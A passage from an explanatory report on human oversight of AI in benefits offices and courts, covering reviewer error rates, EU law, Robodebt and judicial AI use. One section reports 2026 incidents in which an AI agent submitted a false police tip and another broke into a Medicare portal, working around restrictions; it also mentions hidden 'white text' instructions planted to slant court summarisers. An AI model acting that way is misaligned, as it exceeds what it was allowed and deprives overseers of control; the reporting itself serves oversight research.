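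It can also be unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still reasonably think the selection fair, because the difference is one person. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context than on such statistics.

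The office's duty to provide "necessary support" may be easier to enforce. An inspector can compare the target of 80 letters a day with the time it takes to read a file, without having to prove what any caseworker was thinking.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, for both providers and deployers. They also warn that, after the SCHUFA judgment, an office can meet both Articles and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because even a well-trained reviewer who knows about automation bias may let the output determine the result.

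### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act's oversight rule sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database to find out whose it is. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

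Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 50 are false, and each reviewer catches 60% of the false matches and wrongly rejects 3% of the true ones. One reviewer lets 20 false matches through and rejects about 29 true ones. If two people must confirm each match and their mistakes are independent, only 8 false matches get through, but the reviewers reject about 56 true ones. Adding the second reviewer is worthwhile if acting on a false match means arresting the wrong person.

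A benefits office that wants a second reviewer has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table applies the same rates to draft refusals, 5% of which are wrong before review.

| Rule | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 3% | 4.9% |
| Either of two reviewers can change the draft | 84% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Both must agree to change it | 36% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
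| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 65% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Letting either reviewer change a draft makes the results worse than no review, because most drafts are correct and each reviewer might spoil them. The third reviewer makes a large difference and would see only the drafts on which the first two disagree, about 8% of the total.

These figures hold only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. If a summary omits the second doctor's letter, every caseworker who relies on that summary will miss it. A reviewer who sees her colleague's initials on a draft may also assume that the colleague has read the file. The requirement in Article 14(5) that reviewers check "separately" is a sensible precaution for any office that uses two reviewers, and each should receive the evidence without the other's verdict.

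EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or detention, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Blame without control

A person who checks outputs may take the blame for a system she could not control. Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match, where the blame shifted to the officers who had used the software. Green draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 called people in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

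The caseworker with 80 letters a day is in this position. She signed Mrs Lind's refusal, but she did not choose the chatbot, write its instructions or set her own target. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed overseers "the last and weakest link" in the chain of oversight, and fear that these overseers will carry a disproportionate burden because the Act requires so little of the organisation around them.

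Organisations can benefit from having a human in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, the use of environmental language to make a product look better than it is. They trace the loop to control engineering, where an operator receives information from a remote machine and sends instructions back. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping her informed. A public body that uses the phrase may therefore lead people to think that someone is in control when she is only being kept informed.

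A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, gave companies a reason to claim that a human played a role in their systems, because it would have excluded such systems. The *Humanwashing* paper recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If the person has no evident effect, the paper treats the claim as probable humanwashing. This test is strict, because few offices have measured what their reviewers achieve, and some reviewers may be doing good work that nobody has recorded. The paper is an argument about language and does not estimate how common empty claims are.

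Giving reviewers more authority would answer part of the criticism. Washington State's law on facial recognition requires that a human reviewer have "the authority to alter the decision under review", according to ECGI, a research network on corporate governance. But the Polish employment advisors had that authority too, and some of their managers discouraged them from using it. An office that wants reviewers to use their authority should count the time overrides take towards the daily target. It should also stop requiring caseworkers to justify rejecting a draft in writing but not approving one, since this makes approval easier.

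The work also has to be bearable. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. They also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, understand how the system reached its marks, contribute something meaningful and compare notes with other reviewers. The workshops were small and examined how people experienced the task, so researchers still need to test whether meeting these wishes would help reviewers catch more errors.

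Reviewers should keep some responsibility. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for results among the factors that influence automation bias, and a caseworker who is not accountable may check less carefully. A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could have changed. The caseworker would answer for ignoring a letter she had time to read, her manager for the target of 80, and the provider for a summariser that drops attachments without warning.

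### Checking the whole arrangement

Even a caseworker with time and authority can't decide whether the office should use a chatbot for refusals. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty tools look acceptable. Green proposes making institutions, instead of individual reviewers, the main safeguard.

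Under the proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public must then be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Under Green's proposal, Mrs Lind's office would have to explain why the chatbot should draft refusals when it could list the medical evidence for the caseworker. The office would also have to test its caseworkers with the chatbot before launch and publish how many errors they caught. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is weaker than this because it needs nobody's approval. A lack of evidence that caseworkers catch errors would count against the chatbot under Green's proposal, while at present an office can usually introduce the tool and leave others to show that the checking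 fails.

Approval has its own weaknesses. It can go out of date as soon as the provider updates the model. A majority may also accept a tool that treats a minority badly, for example in decisions about disability allowances, which most voters never claim. It's also hard to prove that oversight works where people disagree about the right answer. This is especially hard for courts because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the only way to test the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

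Institutions can fail as well, so someone must supervise them. Some democratic theorists recommend "institutionalised distrust", designing rules on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or have bad motives. Elections limit how long a politician stays in power, and a jury has several members in case one is corrupt. For AI oversight, this could mean rotating auditors so that they don't depend on one provider for repeat business, dividing powers between several bodies, allowing appeals and publishing the results of reviewer tests. Rotation can conflict with the need for expertise. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to influence, but she may leave soon after learning where the provider's chatbot goes wrong.

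Judges have more authority and independence than almost any other reviewer, so courts are a strong test of whether individual review can work. Banks (2026) considers in *Judges-in-the-loop?* whether judges who use high-risk decision support systems should also be responsible for overseeing them. After assessing these judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that the task is too big for them alone and proposes a different way of involving judges in oversight.

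A paper from Tilburg University, *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), also argues that judges should not be solely responsible, since they may not fully control the systems they use. It calls for dedicated oversight bodies that combine human involvement in a system's design with human review. Such a body could test a court's summariser on hundreds of closed cases, which no judge would have time to do between hearings. It would have to be independent of the government, because whoever decides what the summariser leaves out can influence what judges know about a case.

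### What institutions cannot see

An oversight body works mainly with samples, averages and complaints. It may find that 2% of refusals rest on a summary that omits a letter from the file, without knowing that Mrs Lind's is one of them. Even if the public has approved the chatbot, only someone who opens her file can help her before the refusal is sent.

Some important facts are not in any file. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong and learns that the student is looking after siblings at home. No audit of the school's marking system would have revealed this. They present the example as a case for empathy, but it also shows the value of asking, which a caseworker can do by telephone.

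Individual reviewers miss other things. A caseworker who handles one claim at a time can't notice a pattern like the racial bias in the University of Washington's hiring experiment. Where the law gives the decision to a person, an office therefore needs both kinds of check. Mrs Lind's office could divide the work like this:

- The provider shows which documents each summary used and supplies a mode for planting errors.
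- Managers set caseloads according to how long files take to read, and take responsibility for using the chatbot.
- A specialist team tests every new version on old claims and examines a sample of finished decisions.
- The caseworker reads the evidence and decides the claim.
- Mrs Lind receives the list of documents and can report what is missing.
- An outside body inspects the test results and can order the office to stop using the chatbot.

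These people also have to report the errors they find. If in one week the caseworker finds three letters that the summariser omitted, she needs to tell someone who can have it repaired or withdrawn. Otherwise she will correct three claims, but her colleagues will keep signing refusals based on summaries with the same fault.

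## At what moment the check should come

If the caseworker finds the missing medical letter before she approves the refusal, Mrs Lind gets her allowance on time. If an auditor finds it a year later, the office can pay what it owes, but Mrs Lind will have lived for a year without the money.

A person can review an output before it takes effect, intervene while the system is running, or correct the result afterwards. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential, because someone can still step in before an output takes effect. But holding outputs back delays every decision, including the correct ones, and some mistakes are easy to correct later.

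Intervening in a running system is harder than reviewing its output before it takes effect, because someone has to notice the problem in time. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer to someone. A welfare system, for example, should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

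Noticing the problem may not be enough either. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic control system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots, who knew little about the system and had too little training on it, struggled to override it in two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. A supervisor in a benefits office has more time than a pilot, but she may get no warning, because a wrong entry in a payment register looks just like a correct one.

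Correction afterwards can draw on the most information, including the claimant's own account, but by then the decision has already affected someone.

### A wrongly stopped allowance

An office can choose between these moments by asking whether it can undo the output's effect, how fast the harm grows, and whether the affected person will know there is something to contest.

Suppose Mrs Lind's neighbour, Mr Holm, has the same illness and already receives the allowance of €400 a month. At his yearly review, a chatbot that can edit the payment register overlooks a medical letter and stops his payments. His next payment is due in three weeks.

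| Mistake found | Can the office undo it? | Harm so far | Does Mr Holm know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | Yes, by restoring the entry | None | No, but he doesn't need to |
| After a month | Mostly, but late fees may remain | €400 missing and part of the rent unpaid | He sees that the money is missing, but may not know why |
| After an eight-month appeal | The money, but not a lost home | €3,200 missing, debts, perhaps an eviction | Yes, or he would not have appealed |

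The US Supreme Court has given different answers on whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops paying someone's benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because people with no other income might be unable to live while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability insurance first and hold the hearing later, because the insurance did not depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly medical reports, and a claimant who won would receive the missed payments.

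The second ruling treated the effect as largely reversible, although the Court acknowledged that claimants could wait more than a year for a final decision. A dissenting judge pointed out that George Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his benefits ended. Back pay would not have returned the house. (*Mathews* is also the source of the balancing test that Citron criticises.)

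Some effects are so hard to reverse that a later remedy is no use. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that when asylum seekers face a real risk of torture if a state removes them, their appeal must automatically suspend the removal. The same reasoning favours checking any output that could lead to an arrest before anyone acts on it, because a later remedy cannot undo time spent in custody.

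Harm can also grow because the same fault affects more people every day. Suppose it wrongly stops *k* allowances a day, and the office restores none of them until it discovers the fault after *T* days. The first claimants have then gone *T* days without money and the most recent have gone almost none, so the average is *T*/2. The total number of days that people have spent without their allowance is roughly:

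*kT*²/2

At five wrongful stops a day, the total is 2,250 days if the office finds the fault after 30 days, and 144,000 if it takes 240 days. Taking eight times as long to find the fault causes 64 times the harm. An office that waits for its first appeal ruling before looking for a pattern takes a much larger risk than one would expect from Mr Holm's case alone. Regular sampling can expose a common fault sooner.

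Whether people notice a mistake depends on the kind of output. Mr Holm will notice that his money has stopped. Someone a system has moved down a waiting list or marked for a fraud investigation may notice nothing. People are also unlikely to report a payment that is slightly too high, and they may learn of the mistake only when the office demands the money back.

Mistakes that many people can see at once tend to get a faster response. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm beforehand. But students and their schools could see the results on the same morning, and the government abandoned the A-level grades four days after publishing them. By then, some students had already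 lost a university place.

### Rights that begin after the decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest an automated decision, but these rights help only people who use them. An organisation normally has one month to act on a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. The Article doesn't require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime, so Mr Holm could go three months without his allowance even if the office meets the deadline.

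If the office relies on a statute instead of a contract or consent, he may not have these rights and would have to look for safeguards in that statute. The UK's Article 22C is simpler for claimants because its safeguards apply to significant solely automated decisions whatever their legal basis.

An office can't claim that a person made a decision just because someone reviews it later on request. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has an employee look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The decision is still solely automated, because the employee gets involved only after it has been made.

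To contest a decision well, Mr Holm needs to know how the office reached it. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment about the Austrian phone customer. The Court based her right to an explanation on Article 15 of the GDPR, which covers access to personal data. It reasoned that without an explanation she could not effectively use her rights under Article 22(3).

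The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

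A benefits office could produce this kind of explanation for a chatbot's recommendation by rerunning Mr Holm's review with the overlooked letter at the top of the file. If the chatbot then recommends continuing his allowance, he knows what went wrong. The office would have to run each version several times, because chatbots can give different answers to the same file.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person made the decision, so it would cover a refusal by Ben, the caseworker who reads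 only the summary.

Article 86 would not cover a refusal based on a summariser that is exempt from the high-risk category, even if the summary caused the mistake. Claimants probably can't use Article 86 yet either. It depends on the high-risk classification, which is in a chapter that lawmakers postponed and will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, although Article 86 itself is outside that chapter.

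### Most people do not appeal

Figures from American health insurance show how much a system that relies on complaints can miss. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, private plans that cover older Americans under a federal programme refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those.

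The refusals that nobody appealed were probably right more often than those that were appealed, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But there were about 2.8 million of them, so if one in ten was wrong, some 280,000 people never got an approval they should have had, almost as many as the roughly 306,000 who won on appeal.

A high success rate on appeal can therefore mislead managers. They may take it as proof that the safeguard works, although most people never appeal. Or they may assume that because four-fifths of appeals succeed, four-fifths of all refusals are wrong, although the appeals are not a random sample. To find out how many refusals are wrong, the office would have to re-examine some of those that nobody contested.

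The procedure discourages some people. In the UK, most benefit claimants must ask the department to reconsider, normally within a month, before they can appeal to a tribunal. People who give up after the department confirms its decision don't appear in the tribunal's figures. Mrs Lind could well be among them if she believes her refusal letter.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

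The Australian authorities running the Robodebt scheme and the Dutch tax authority kept making the same mistakes for years while people complained and appealed. Robodebt used a simple calculation, and the Dutch authority relied mainly on strict rules and its own staff, with some help from a purpose-built risk model, so neither case involved general-purpose AI.

Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The authorities treated anything above the income the person had reported as undeclared income. To disprove the debt, people often had to find payslips several years old.

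In 2017, tribunal members began to rule that this averaging could not prove a debt. Their rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the government neither challenged them in a higher court nor changed the scheme. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it also conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

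The government refunded the money but could not undo all the other harm. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt claims.

An earlier check might not have prevented this. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method did not comply with social security law, but officials went ahead. Review before launch protects people only if the reviewers can stop the launch or someone with that power follows their advice.

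In the Netherlands, the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the nursery's fees. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a model that scored applications for risk and gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

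Many parents appealed, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years before abandoning it in October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, when estimates usually put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 the authorities had recognised about 40,000 as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

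The appeals failed for different reasons. In Australia, appeals led to correct rulings that never reached the people running the scheme. In the Netherlands, the court accepted the same harsh reading of the law as the authority it was reviewing, so more appeals would not have helped. An office that depends on appeals therefore needs to send each ruling to whoever can change the system, and to have someone outside the appeal body check whether the rule itself is sound.

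### When the output is an action

A reviewer can reject a chatbot's draft letter before it is sent, but an AI agent can send the letter itself, so there may be no draft to review. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to notice what an agent has done. In both, AI companies were testing their own agents or using them internally, and no public authority had chosen to use them.

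On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model used the tip form to report that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

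The police learned of the tip from Anthropic. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police have not explained why it was marked as spam, so there is no evidence that a person read it and recognised it as false.

The other incident happened in Australia on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public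 and non-public data.

OpenAI told the authorities that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
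| The company has found it | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after 54 days |
| The company notifies the authority | 7 October, after 81 days | 10 September, after 83 days |

The delays were partly due to late detection. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reports, and nobody could have watched all of those live. But OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about four weeks after recording the breach internally. Anthropic took nine days to notify the Philadelphia police, who called the total delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

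The Australian government lost further time after the warning arrived. OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness five days after the email. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach only after nine days. A public body that expects such warnings about agents needs an inbox that someone monitors around the clock and a rule about whom to call next.

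Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it had identified as minimal. That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, but human oversight contributed little to that outcome. If the tip had named a real person and reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough for an investigation, or even an arrest. The person would have had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had started the investigation.

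### Approving actions before they happen

An approval step would probably have stopped the false tip, because submitting a form is a distinct act that software can hold until a person agrees. It might not have stopped the Medicare breach. An agent looking for a way past a barrier may not ask for approval, and the person who set the research task had no reason to expect a request. Fortune reports that Anthropic uses "persistence" for a related pattern in its own models, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Approval therefore has to rest on limits the agent cannot remove. An office that doesn't want its agent to use other organisations' websites should block the agent's access to them, since an instruction may not be enough.

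The Philadelphia instructions also show the weakness of listing forbidden actions, because whoever writes the list has to think of everything. An office can instead list what the agent may do alone and hold everything else for a person to check. The listed actions can then go ahead without waiting, and they still rest on a human choice, made in advance. The ICO similarly explains that a business that decides beforehand which payment cards to accept has made that decision itself, even if software applies it.

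Approving every step would be unworkable. An agent that handles 200 claims a day and takes 40 steps on each takes 8,000 steps a day. Approving them at ten seconds each would take about 22 hours, and nobody could judge a step properly in ten seconds. Most of the steps, such as opening a document or searching for a date, change nothing for the claimant. If 20 of the 200 claims end in a refusal or a stopped payment, a caseworker could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours.

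Even well-chosen approvals cause delay. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues (2023) that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with slow people holding up fast systems and inflexible systems making it harder for people to use their judgement. Who is worse off because of the delay depends on what happens while the output waits. If the agent proposes stopping Mr Holm's allowance, he can keep receiving it until a caseworker approves, but if it proposes granting Mrs Lind's, she has no money until someone reviews her claim.

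Suppose the agent proposes to stop 1,000 allowances of €400 a month, 20 of them wrongly, and the office delays each stop for three days so a reviewer can check it. During the delay, the office pays about €39,000 to the 980 people who no longer qualify. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors saves 12 people from a wrongful stop. If each stop would have lasted eight months, those 12 people would have lost about €38,000 in total. The two amounts are nearly equal, so the case for waiting rests on the evictions and debts that back pay can't undo. The case is stronger if the office can recover the extra three days' money without causing hardship.

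For grants, it is better on balance to pay first and check later, because a delay hurts the many people who qualify. The office must then decide who pays for the mistakes it finds. If it demands the money back years later, as the Australian and Dutch authorities did, claimants can face an unexpected debt. The office could avoid this by setting a short deadline for its own corrections and writing off overpayments it finds after that if the claimant acted honestly.

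## Judges and lawyers who use AI

If Mrs Lind appeals, a tribunal judge will decide whether the benefits office was right to refuse her claim. The judge may use AI too, for example to transcribe the hearing or summarise the file. If that summary also leaves out the second doctor's letter and the judge relies on it, the appeal will repeat the office's mistake. Only a higher court can then correct it, and most cases never reach one.

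### How close the output comes to the ruling

Judicial uses of AI differ in how much of the decision they leave to the judge. The table starts with the use furthest from the ruling and gives, for each use, an error it could cause in Mrs Lind's appeal.

| Use | Possible error | What the judge must check |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the hearing | "I can't walk to the shop" loses its "not" | The recording, wherever exact words matter |
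| Searching for law | The tool finds last year's rules or invents a case | Each source in an official database, and whether the search missed any |
| Summarising the file | The second doctor's letter is missing | The documents themselves |
| Drafting the ruling | The draft gives a reason the judge never considered | Whether each finding is her own and has evidence behind it |
| Proposing an outcome | The tool recommends dismissing the appeal | The proposal against a view she formed before reading it |

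The order is only a rough guide to the danger. One wrong word in a transcript can decide a case, but the judge and the parties heard the witness and can check the recording. An omission from a summary is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look for it.

Judges who adopted AI early seem to keep mostly to safer uses. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed 13 US state and federal judges in late 2025 for *Judicial use of generative AI*. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that these judges mainly used AI for lower-risk tasks, though some had it summarise long filings or draft text. Several treated it like an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew, which makes false answers easier to spot. However, a judge whose knowledge is out of date may accept an answer that repeats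 her mistake.

Federal judges also use AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A procedural history is a list of events that a clerk can check against the court's register. Questions for a hearing carry more risk because they influence what evidence the judge hears. If the AI suggests no question about Mrs Lind's health in the spring, she may never get to explain what changed.

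A summary can influence a ruling through its order and wording as well as what it omits. It determines which facts the judge reads first, how much space each side gets and how certain each statement sounds. For example, a summary might accurately report that Mrs Lind "claims" her condition worsened but leave out that a doctor had confirmed it.

The parties are also badly placed to correct such a summary. Each side normally sees the other's documents and can answer them, but neither sees the summary that the judge's software produced. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales, warns of "white text", instructions hidden in a document so that software reads them but people don't. A party could use white text to make a summariser play down the other side's evidence.

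Under the English guidance, judges "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who does this can use an AI summary to find her way around a long file, and will probably notice if the summary is slanted. A court could add another check by sending the summary to both sides before the hearing and asking them what it leaves out.

### The trial in Pakistan

The best evidence on the effects of giving judges a chatbot comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's total. Working with the national judicial academy, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword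 and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The answer cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open.

The researchers assigned judges at random to three groups. The usage figures are estimated differences from the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Logins per judge | Prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
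| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | None | None |

The groups are unequal because the academy wanted more judges to receive both the tool and the targeted course. The targeted course had six 90-minute online lectures with practical assignments. Judges learned about invented citations and practised checking answers against the sources. Those who took it used JudgeGPT far more than those who received only access and a general course.

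Compared with the general course, the targeted course also led judges to use AI more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent. The course had warned that language models are especially likely to invent answers to such questions. Mehmood and colleagues regard summarising as a suitable, bounded task. This is reasonable if the judge also reads the file. If she reads only the summary, she can't see what it leaves out, whereas she could check an answer to a legal question by looking it up.

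In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they had already settled the legal conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the model to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from them. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That seems right on average, but one in five is a large share for the requests that come closest to deciding the case.

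The trial found that courts resolved more cases. Court records were available only by district and only up to the end of 2024, so the researchers could not compare the three groups directly. They instead compared districts by the share of judges assigned to JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, the estimated increase was 1,848 resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% of their average.

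The gain is surprisingly large for so little use. If it came entirely from the trained judges, each would have resolved about 32% more cases. A typical judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, so this would be roughly 440 extra cases a year. Judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks. Perhaps they reused the same improved text in many cases, or the course itself helped them work better.

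Differences between districts may also explain part of the gain. Judges chose whether to take part, so a district with many volunteers could have been improving for other reasons. The researchers found no important differences between more and less exposed districts beforehand, and trained judges did not report working longer hours. The programme therefore probably had an effect, but it is less certain how large the effect was and how much of it came from the chatbot.

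### What appeals and well-written rulings cannot show

A case counts as resolved when the court closes it, whether or not the right side won. Mehmood and colleagues therefore looked at appeals as a sign of quality. On average, people appealed in about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, counting only appeals to another judge within the district courts.

Appeals can fall even if more rulings are wrong. A losing party may not have the money to appeal, or may not know that the judge overlooked a document. A more polished ruling could also persuade people not to appeal cases they should have won. Figures on how often higher courts overturn rulings would be more informative, but they won't be available for years and will cover only the cases that someone appealed. The small fall in appeals in the trial is also uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

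The researchers also collected about 4,000 rulings that participating judges had written before and after the training. A language model compared earlier and later rulings by the same judge for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. This difference is only weakly significant. Readability, length and bias in how judges wrote about women or religion showed no clear change.

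Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked some of the comparisons without knowing which ruling was which. Their combined view matched the model's 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the model judges legal writing about as well as another lawyer. But comparing two rulings will not reveal that one of them leaves out a decisive medical letter, since its reasoning may be clear without the letter.

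Testing directly whether rulings are correct would require the case files. Experienced judges could decide a random sample of closed cases afresh, without seeing the original rulings or knowing whether AI had helped to write them. Where the judges disagree with each other, the test could show only whether the original ruling fell within the range of views they found defensible. It would still catch overlooked evidence, repealed laws and miscalculated deadlines.

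Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saved the court system $38.50 for every dollar spent, based mainly on the salaries of the extra judges the courts would have needed to resolve as many cases. The estimate does not include the cost of any additional wrong rulings, because nobody has measured whether there were any.

### Two orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had to withdraw orders containing serious errors after lawyers for the parties pointed them out. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Both judges later admitted to Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used generative AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

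Particle News' *Judges acknowledge AI-driven errors in court orders after Grassley inquiry* reports Neals' explanation that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission in a securities case and that the court had issued the draft by mistake. It also reports that a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a drafting aid.

*Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that both judges said the erroneous drafts had been released without their offices' usual review. Even a careful reviewer cannot catch errors in a draft she never receives, so a court that relies on review also needs a way to stop anyone from publishing an unreviewed order, such as a filing system that requires a second person's approval.

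Neals issued a written ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and introduced several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and staff must attach a printed copy of each case it cites. This should expose invented cases, because staff won't be able to find them to print. It won't expose a false quotation attributed to a defendant, which the second reviewer would have to check against the case file.

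The ban on AI depends on staff obeying it, and the intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT without permission. The extra reviews help even if someone breaks the ban. They would also catch some purely human mistakes, although clerks who have to check every draft twice will finish fewer drafts.

### Invented law in a South African judgment

In South Africa, similar errors appeared in a judgment about where two children would go to school. Their divorced father wanted to move them from a private to a public school, but an acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench) refused. The judge later ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father sought to appeal. That second judgment cited a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, in five paragraphs.

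The judgment contained about a dozen faulty references. Some gave a real case the reference number of an unrelated one, and others attributed a passage from one judgment to another. The acting judge also wrongly wrote that one side's lawyer had supplied some of the references. Both sides agreed before the appeal court that these were errors.

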